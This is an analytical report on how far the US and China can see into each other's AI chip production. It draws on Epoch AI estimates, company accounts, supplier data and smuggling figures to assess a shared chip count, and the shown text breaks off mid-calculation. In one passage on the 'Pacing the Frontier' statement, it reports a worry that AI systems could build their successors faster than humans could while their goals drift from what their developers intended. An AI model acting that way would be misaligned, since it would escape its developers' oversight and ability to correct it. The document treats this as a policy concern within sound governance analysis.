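# Unequal visibility into US and Chinese AI chip production and the prospects for a shared count

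## What a shared count of AI chips would require

In a shared count of AI chips, the United States and China would each declare how many AI chips they make and hold, and each would check the other's figures. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them and rely on factories in Taiwan to make them. China's leading designer is Huawei, which increasingly depends on factories inside China.

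The case for counting chips is that they are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that inspectors can control hardware far more easily than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. A limit on computing power, or a joint slowdown in AI development, would therefore probably start from an agreed number of chips. No such number exists, and US production is easier to count than Chinese production. Nvidia and most of its suppliers publish accounts, but outsiders have to piece together Huawei's production from scattered evidence.

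### From wafer to server

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or the finished device, which may hold several. A count has to use one meaning, and the usual choice is the finished device.

Production starts with a silicon wafer. A foundry (a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs) prints circuits onto the wafer and cuts it into logic dies, the pieces that do the computing. A single die can reach only about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several dies into one device. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. In advanced packaging, a packaging plant joins the logic dies and HBM by setting them side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon dense with copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Assemblers then build the packaged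 chips into servers and racks. Some dies, stacks and packages fail during production, and the share that works is called the yield.

| Step | Nvidia | Google and Amazon | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Google with Broadcom (TPU); Amazon (Trainium) | Huawei (Ascend) |
| Logic dies | TSMC, Taiwan | TSMC | SMIC, China; leftover dies from TSMC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The same three | CXMT and XMC, China; stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
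| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Mostly TSMC | Chinese packaging firms |
| Servers | Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese | Contract manufacturers | Huawei and Chinese partners |

The American designers compete with one another, but their chips pass through nearly the same few plants. Anyone who can observe TSMC's production can see most of their output.

Huawei's parts come from a more varied mix of suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts in large quantities, and in Epoch's model the stockpile runs out in 2026. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and one version, the 950PR, probably replaces HBM with a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume. Counting chips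 only at SMIC in 2025 would therefore have missed a good part of what Huawei built that year.

A shared count would also need a common rule for when to count a chip, because months can pass between a foundry finishing a wafer and a customer receiving the chip. When Epoch AI compares chip sales with the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, it corrects for this delay by shifting demand for each component back to the quarter in which the chipmaker used it, and by adjusting for chips that Nvidia and its American rival AMD have made but not yet sold. Two governments could both report honestly for 2026 and still disagree by a quarter's output if one counted finished packages and the other counted deliveries.

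### The 2026 numbers

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 5.9 million chips for Nvidia and 1.5 million for Huawei. Epoch gets the Nvidia figure, roughly, by dividing revenue by estimated prices, and the Huawei figure by estimating how many chips the available memory could support. In 2025, Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips and Huawei produced about 800,000.

Chips differ so much in power that a bare tally misleads. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as its yardstick the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022:

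H100e = number of chips × (processing power of one chip ÷ processing power of one H100)

Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has roughly half the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's 2026 chips average nearly four H100s each. Measured in H100 equivalents, Nvidia's output is 23 million and Huawei's is 0.88 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but produces less than 4 percent as much computing power, and that figure reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

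If an agreement allowed both countries the same number of chips, and each filled its quota with its leading company's 2026 mix, the United States would get nearly seven times as much computing power as China. A quota in H100e would remove that advantage, but each side would then have to declare and prove what its chips can do as well as how many there are. H100e is also a paper measure that leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips fall further behind in actual use than they do in H100e, mainly because Huawei's software is less mature.

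Comparing Nvidia with Huawei gives a fair idea of the scale of the gap, but a treaty would need national totals, which include other companies' chips. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Those were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce in the whole year. China also has other chip designers, including Cambricon.

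### Production, stock and the declaration

For a shared count, each government would first formally declare the AI chips it makes and holds. Each would then compare the other's declaration with its own evidence and ask about any discrepancies.

Production and stock are separate quantities, and a declaration needs both. Production is a flow: the chips that leave the packaging plants in a year. Stock is everything a country has accumulated and still has. Simple bookkeeping ties them together:

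stock at year's end = stock at year's start + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

If a government declares all of these terms, a checker can test them against one another and against outside evidence. A country that understated its production would have to understate its closing stock by the same amount and hide the extra chips from anyone counting in the data centres.

Recent production makes up most of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the AI computing power sold worldwide up to January 2026 at just over 15 million H100e. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is one and a half times that amount. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continued, the latest year's chips would always account for about 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold. A count that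 starts late could therefore still be useful, because errors about older chips would matter less within a few years, provided that somebody tracks new production closely.

The stock of chips is harder to assign to a country than production is, although even production is complicated, since most of the output the United States would declare as its own is made in Taiwan. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the largest owners of Nvidia's computing power are American firms (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). It assigns every Huawei chip to Chinese customers because it lacks evidence of significant sales abroad. But China's stock also includes chips from other companies. Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders", in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions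 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres overseas, and negotiators would have to decide before the count began whether to include those chips in China's total.

A shared count would also require locating the chips and keeping track of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating them once, either through self-reporting backed by physical inspection or by monitoring the foundries, and then monitoring them continuously. A low-technology version could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a covert site may be difficult to detect, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow. The count would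 have to cover more than the giant data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large one.

Inspectors cannot count chips that nobody has declared. An inspector who confirms that a data centre holds 100,000 chips still cannot rule out another 100,000 somewhere else. Harack and colleagues list proving such a negative among the basic difficulties of verifying any AI agreement, and this difficulty is the main reason an independent estimate of total production is so valuable. An inspector who knows roughly how many chips a country could have made can put an upper limit on how many it could have hidden.

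### Visibility, and who is looking

A convenient measure of the quality of that independent estimate is the width of the error range that outsiders can defend with evidence. The evidence matters because anyone can produce a narrow range by being overconfident. For example, a country's production is highly visible if outsiders can show that it lies between 95 and 105 percent of their best estimate, and poorly visible if they can only show that it lies between half and double that estimate.

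Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales data have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. An interval that wide around the median estimate for Huawei would run from roughly 1 million chips to a little over 2 million. If Huawei had made 1.5 million chips and Beijing declared 1.1 million, an American official with no better data would have no grounds for calling the declaration false.

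The absolute width of an uncertainty range matters as well as its proportional width. The same factor of two around Nvidia's 23 million H100e would leave a range about 16 million wide, some eighteen times Huawei's entire output. A Chinese official might reasonably care more about that range than about the quality of Nvidia's accounts. Not every American chip is well documented, either. Epoch AI groups Amazon's Trainium with Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C as less well documented, at least in their memory specifications.

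The width of the range also depends on who is looking, and three observers matter for a count:

- **The public**, meaning researchers, journalists and financial analysts, who work from company accounts, customs records, teardowns and leaks. Anyone can check their reasoning, which makes their estimates useful in a dispute.
- **The rival's intelligence service**, which has all of that plus satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Its range is probably narrower, but nobody outside knows by how much, and it may be unable to prove its point without exposing a source.
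- **An inspector with agreed access**, who can walk through a plant or read its records, though only at the sites and on the terms that the host has accepted.

Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, which work without the other state's cooperation, from cooperative ones, in which a "Prover" tries to demonstrate that it is keeping to the agreement and a "Verifier" weighs the evidence. In a mutual count, each government would play both roles. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are good enough to show the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power supply, but are of limited use for finding out what its computers are running. A chip count falls between the two. It requires more detail than a broad outline, but nobody has to look inside the machines, so it ought to be one of the easier things for two suspicious governments to check.

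### Where diplomacy stands

The two governments have not agreed on a count of chips, and the published accounts of their talks in 2026 do not mention one.

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

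People inside the AI industry have pushed for something more ambitious. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they signed as individuals rather than on behalf of their companies. Fortune (2026) reported that one of their central worries was that AI systems could take over much of the work of designing their successors, perhaps building them faster than humans could, while the systems' goals or behaviour departed from what their developers intended.

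The statement does not mention chips, but *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm amodo, responds to its request by listing some claims that governments might want to verify, such as that a given set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Still, its examples make it fairly clear that counting chips has to come first, because a promise about what one set of chips is doing offers little assurance if the other side does not know how many more chips there are.

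The two countries resumed official talks in September 2026 with a dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American account, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese one, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), match on both points. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

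According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. In the same week, the US Commerce Department took further steps to limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be the unresolved issue.

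## Counting American-designed chips from company accounts

Nvidia rarely discloses how many AI chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate Nvidia's chip sales, and is more confident in those estimates than in its figures for any other chipmaker.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data centre division sells computing hardware and the networking equipment that links it. Epoch AI starts from the computing revenue, which has made up 80 to 85 percent of the division's total in recent years, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the rest among chip models. Nvidia publishes no consistent breakdown by model, but its executives give substantial clues when they discuss quarterly results. They said Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly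 70 percent of computing revenue in the following quarter. Epoch then divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices, which it collects from news reports, analysts and Nvidia's own statements.

In the quarter from August to October 2025, for example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $43.03 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Subtracting 3 percent for software and cloud services leaves about $41.7 billion. Most of that came from two Blackwell models. The newer B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue and the B200 for the rest. Nvidia still sold some older chips, which the simplified calculation below excludes.

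| Chip | Revenue | Epoch AI's price range | Chips at the middle price | Chips at the highest and lowest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $27.8 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 645,000 | 568,000–732,000 |
| B200 | $13.9 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 374,000 | 331,000–422,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.02 million | 0.90–1.15 million |

The total is about a million chips, and uncertainty about prices alone could move it by 12 or 13 percent either way. The split between models matters less here because the two chips have similar prices. If the B300's share were half instead of two-thirds, the total would rise by less than 3 percent. The split matters far more when Nvidia sells cheap and expensive chips at the same time. At Epoch's 2024 prices, a billion dollars of revenue could come from 35,000 H100s or from 82,000 H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export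 rules.

Prices are hard to determine because big customers negotiate them privately. For the H100 in 2024, Epoch AI found reports ranging from $20,000 to $40,000 and settled on $25,000 to $32,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its computing revenue pays for other components. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server was priced 38 percent higher than its chips alone. However, most customers buy their servers from other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch estimates that the extra components made up less than 10 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2023, and it sets its price ranges wide enough to cover them.

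### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method when he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 6 million Blackwells. Both figures excluded China. The Blackwell figure counted each of the two dies in a package separately, so it represented 3 million finished chips. If a government counted the same way in a declaration, it would double its reported total without producing more chips.

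Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Blackwell figure is about 15 percent too low and the Hopper figure 7 or 8 percent too high, so the combined total is only 2 percent short. Epoch suspects it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high. The shortfall would be larger in H100-equivalents, because each Blackwell has more than twice the computing power of a Hopper.

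The 15 percent gap on Blackwell is a better guide to the method's accuracy than the 2 percent gap on Hopper, because Epoch raised its price range partly in response to Huang's figures. Reports from late 2024 put the H100 at $20,000 to $25,000. The model's revenue split implied Hopper sales of about $126 billion, compared with Huang's figure of $100 billion. At the $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply, $126 billion would have meant 5 million chips.

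Huang's figures left out chips made for China, but one of those chips, the H20, allows a smaller test of counting from company accounts. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in outside reports.

Each new generation of chips requires new price estimates. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, and said it had shipped the first systems of its next generation, Vera Rubin. Until enough buyers reveal what they paid, estimates for the newest chips will probably be rougher than those for Hopper.

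### What the suppliers' accounts add

Epoch AI's comparison of chip sales with the supply of components provides a second check. Epoch works out how many wafers, how much packaging and how much HBM its sales estimates would have required, and compares the answer with what the suppliers could have provided. For packaging, the calculation is:

packaging wafers needed = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

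Supply estimates come mostly from other companies' figures. TSMC reports revenue for each generation of manufacturing technology, and dividing that by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers sold. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3-nanometre process brought in $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at roughly $20,000 each. For memory, Epoch estimates total HBM revenue by dividing SK Hynix's or Micron's HBM revenue by that company's market share. Packaging is harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish its capacity for CoWoS, the process it uses to package nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch relies on industry reports, which put that capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

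By this estimate, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and only 10 percent of its advanced logic wafers. The supply of logic wafers therefore places almost no limit on hidden production. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers, and TSMC could have switched a few percent of its output to AI chips with little visible effect on its revenue.

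Memory is a much tighter constraint. Nvidia used 69 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, and the four companies left only about 10 percent for everyone else. Even if all of that had gone into secret Nvidia chips, it would have supported only about one-seventh more Nvidia chips than the model counts. Other designers used some of it, so the number of hidden chips it could have supported was probably smaller. But total supply is also an estimate. Epoch AI gives a roughly 5 percent chance that its figures have the four companies using more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, so the 10 percent left over could be entirely due to error. Its quarterly figures are less certain than its annual ones because they also depend on guesses about how long each step of production takes.

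Outside analysts get similar answers. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but the analysts study many of the same company statements and may share the same mistakes.

The suppliers' independence from Nvidia is the more important safeguard. They have their own auditors and shareholders, and most of them answer to regulators in Taipei or Seoul instead of Washington. If Nvidia concealed a fifth of its output, TSMC would still have been paid for the wafers and packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron for the memory. Either those companies would have to falsify their own accounts, or analysts would notice that a large amount of scarce memory was missing, although a lie of a few percent could still go undetected.

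### What the rules require

In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires listed companies to file regular accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A company that announces its results must also file the announcement, as Nvidia did on 17 November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act goes further by requiring listed companies to publish their revenue every month, so TSMC's October sales are public by 10 November. South Korea's Capital Markets Act requires SK Hynix and Samsung to file quarterly, half-yearly and annual reports.

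These rules exist to inform investors about money, and none of them requires a company to publish how many chips it sold, the price of each model or where the chips ended up. American accounting standards require a company to disclose that a single customer provided more than a tenth of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Companies therefore volunteer much of the information that the estimates depend on, including Huang's unit counts and SK Hynix's remark that HBM made up 40 percent of its revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, at the end of 2024. They could legally stop providing such details at any time.

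Nvidia's reported supply commitments, an early sign of how much it plans to build, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026. But *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk claimed that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". If he is right, the reported commitments understate the supply Nvidia has arranged.

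### Google, Amazon and unsold chips

The method works best for a company that sells its chips to others. Google designs its TPUs mainly for its own use and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI has to work from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in 2025. Roughly 65 percent of that came from custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for 90 percent of that portion, which puts Google's spending on TPUs at around $12 billion.

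The price of a TPU is another estimate. Epoch adds up what the parts cost and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI thinks the margin lies between 50 and 65 percent. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the bottom of that range and about $14,300 at the top, so a billion dollars of revenue could mean anywhere from 70,000 to 100,000 chips. The mix of TPU models adds to the uncertainty. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch estimated 441,000 TPUs, with a 90 percent interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

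Amazon's Trainium is harder still to count, and Epoch AI has less confidence in this estimate than in any of its others. Amazon designs the chip itself and rents out computing time on it, so no outside company's accounts contain anything like a sales figure. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had acquired 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements about them, and guesses about what share of the chips they held. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch's estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8, the kind of error one might expect in an estimate for Huawei. One sentence from Amazon was more informative than months of outside research, and Amazon was under no obligation to publish it.

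Sales figures also leave out chips that a company has built but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 while it waited for permission to sell them in China. That stock was nearly as large as Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia's accounts show inventory, which stood at $21.4 billion in January 2026, but they record it at cost and do not list chip models. Epoch AI has to guess how much of it is AI chips and how close the unfinished chips are to completion.

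Analysts can also compare Nvidia's revenue with its customers' spending, because companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet publish what they spend on equipment. This check is weaker for private cloud companies and AI developers, which publish much less. Customers outside the largest cloud companies provided $47.5 billion, or 44 percent, of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter, as secwatch.observer reports, up from about 31 percent a year earlier. Nvidia's total still includes these sales, but outsiders have less evidence of who owns the chips.

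### Knowing that a chip exists but not where it is

A smuggled chip appears in Nvidia's revenue like any other. The accounts show that Nvidia made and sold the chip, but not whether it is now in a country where US law prohibits it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Ignoring smuggling would therefore cause a small error in an American total but could cause a large one in a Chinese total.

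Epoch reached the range by estimating the same flow from both ends. At the export end, it compiled cases from indictments and investigative journalism that together involve about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China, although in the indictment they trace only $510 million of servers there. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China.

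The model discounts these allegations for exaggeration and error, then scales them up for undiscovered smuggling. The result depends mostly on the second adjustment. Epoch assumes that the authorities and the press have detected between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion, with a median of 25 percent, which would make the true total between 1.25 and 10 times the known cases. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This part of the estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e.

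At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an upper bound of 2.3 million. Epoch combines the two estimates into its final range, giving more weight to the one from the export end, which has better evidence for individual cases.

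The blended range is proportionally narrower than either of the two estimates it combines. That narrowing would be justified if the estimates were independent, but several cases appear in both, and the dealers may have been selling some of the same servers that prosecutors describe. The true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's interval.

Earlier estimates do not settle how many chips were smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch's figure of 169,000 chips for the same year is close to the CNAS median, but Epoch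 borrowed much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The US government may not know much more about smuggled chips. CNAS attributes part of the uncertainty to the small budget of the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, and recommends that exporters notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip changes hands. The Chinese government is better placed to investigate because the smuggled chips are on its territory and Chinese law does not forbid their sale, so dealers have less reason to hide from Chinese officials than from American ones.

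Nvidia's accounts have also become less useful for tracing chips. In 2025 the company switched from reporting sales by customers' billing addresses to reporting them by the location of customers' headquarters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The change removed Singapore from the breakdown, although Nvidia does a lot of business there. Billing addresses at least drew attention to places that an unusual number of chips were passing through, though neither address shows where a chip is running.

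### Should Beijing believe the figures?

Chinese state media treat Nvidia's results as ordinary business news. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) repeated the latest revenue and profit figures without questioning them. A government negotiating a limit on AI chips would need to check such figures more closely than a news agency does.

One reason for Beijing to trust the accounts is that investors reward high sales. Companies that falsify their results usually exaggerate them, whereas Beijing would worry that Nvidia had made more chips than it admitted. Hiding chips by underreporting revenue would lower Nvidia's share price.

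Beijing can also check part of the accounts against records held by Chinese customs and buyers. Chips designed for China brought in roughly 15 percent of Nvidia's sales while the US allowed their export, and Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of H20s. If the Chinese records match Nvidia's figures for China, Beijing has some reason to believe the rest, although a company that wanted to deceive China would take care to report those figures accurately.

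The case for distrust has grown stronger in recent weeks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO; WSJ Reports SEC Inquiry* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC may be assessing whether Nvidia misled investors. The SEC has not confirmed an inquiry, and Hürriyet Daily News notes that it could end without charges. Nothing published so far suggests that Nvidia hid any production. If the SEC found that Nvidia had overstated its revenue, estimates of its output would fall. But while the question remains open, a suspicious negotiator has an easy reason to reject the company's accounts.

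Chinese officials could also point out that American law allows some secrecy. Under section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, the head of a national security agency, with authority from the president, can issue a written order releasing a company from its bookkeeping duties on a matter of national security. A secret programme might not need such an order. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so chips sold to the government at cost would bring in about a quarter of the usual revenue, and Epoch's method would count about one in four of them.

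An American order cannot change the books of TSMC or SK Hynix, which would still show full payment for the parts they supplied. For Beijing, the suppliers' accounts are therefore probably better evidence than Nvidia's. They are not neutral evidence, because Taiwan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their security, and Chinese officials may doubt that either would expose an American secret. Still, a large deception would require several companies under three governments to falsify their accounts consistently for years.

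The price of a chip is the least reliable figure in the usual calculation, and Nvidia could make it unnecessary by publishing the number of chips it sells each quarter. The Chinese designer Cambricon already publishes a unit count in its annual report.

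## What China publishes, what it withholds, and why estimates differ

Huawei does not publish a unit count like Cambricon's, so outsiders estimate how many Ascend AI chips it makes. Their figures for 2025 run from 200,000 to 1 million. Much of that spread exists because some estimates cover one model and others the whole range, and some count the chips Huawei sold while others count what Chinese factories could make. The remaining disagreement is over the capacity of SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, which is probably what American negotiators would most want to know.

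### The estimates for 2025

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's AI chip "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most of those chips to stay in China, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also reported.

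Private analysts gave far higher figures. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000 chips, as did Mizuho Securities, whose count includes the old 910A model, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated 805,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

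Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a figure of 300,000 chips for 2025, but this covers only the 910C, which contains two logic dies. Huawei's other main model that year was the 910B, which contains one. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei would have up to 1 million dies for 2025. Making 300,000 910Cs takes 600,000 dies, which leaves enough for up to 400,000 910Bs. That would bring the total to 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's estimate.

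For estimates that count the 910B and 910C separately, the table below converts the figures into dies and H100-equivalents (H100e). It counts a 910B as about 0.35 H100e and a 910C as about 0.77, in line with Epoch AI's data.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | Logic dies | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 1 million | up to 0.37 million |
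| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 0.39 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million | 0.53 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 0.55 million |

Patel and colleagues estimate only 15 percent more chips than Bernstein but about 40 percent more computing power, because they think Huawei had largely switched to the more powerful 910C. Epoch AI favors their estimate of the chip mix, partly because their analysis is much more detailed than the rival figures, which the press reported without the underlying work.

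IDC's 812,000 may be weaker confirmation of the 805,000 than it looks, because the two firms may not have counted the same products. IDC counts accelerator cards shipped in China, and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* reports that 2.2 million of them were Nvidia's. The H20, Nvidia's main legal AI chip for China, brought in $4.6 billion in spring 2025 before Washington restricted it, which is about 400,000 chips at Epoch's prices. IDC must have included many other Nvidia cards, probably cheaper ones, so its Huawei total may include minor products too.

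Counting a narrower category of chips gives a much lower national total. DigiTimes' *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent. That implies shipments of about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of the 1.65 million that IDC attributes to Chinese companies.

The highest estimate for Huawei, 1 million, comes from a report that Nvidia gave the US government while seeking permission to sell more advanced chips in China. The Wire China reviewed the report and found no new modelling of Huawei's capabilities. Nvidia had relied on SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and other outside analysts, so its figure is not independent evidence. Nvidia also had a reason to make Huawei look formidable, and Gregory Allen, an expert on export controls, accused the company of trying to "scare U.S. policymakers". Kessler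 had a reason to favour a low figure, because it would suggest that his department's controls were working, although he also warned the committee against "a false sense of security".

### The dies that TSMC made

The official figure is probably so much lower mainly because Huawei did not get all of its dies from SMIC. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. US rules bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei because TSMC's factories use American technology. According to Reuters (2025), the die matched a design that TSMC had been producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

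Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. After the teardown, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes to China, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the trade blacklist that already included Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* names a second Chinese intermediary, PowerAir.

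Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained this way range from about 2 million to 3 million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of the matching design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. According to Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that they thought Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs, which is 2 million dies. The 750,000 in Zafar's title presumably allows for a quarter of those chips failing during packaging.

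News reports often call these dies "chips", which makes the stockpile sound larger than it was. The Wire China, for example, describes 2 to 3 million AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that 2.9 million dies would make 1.85 million finished chips (800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs).

A rough calculation shows how little Huawei's sales reveal about SMIC:

dies needed = number of 910Bs + 2 × number of 910Cs

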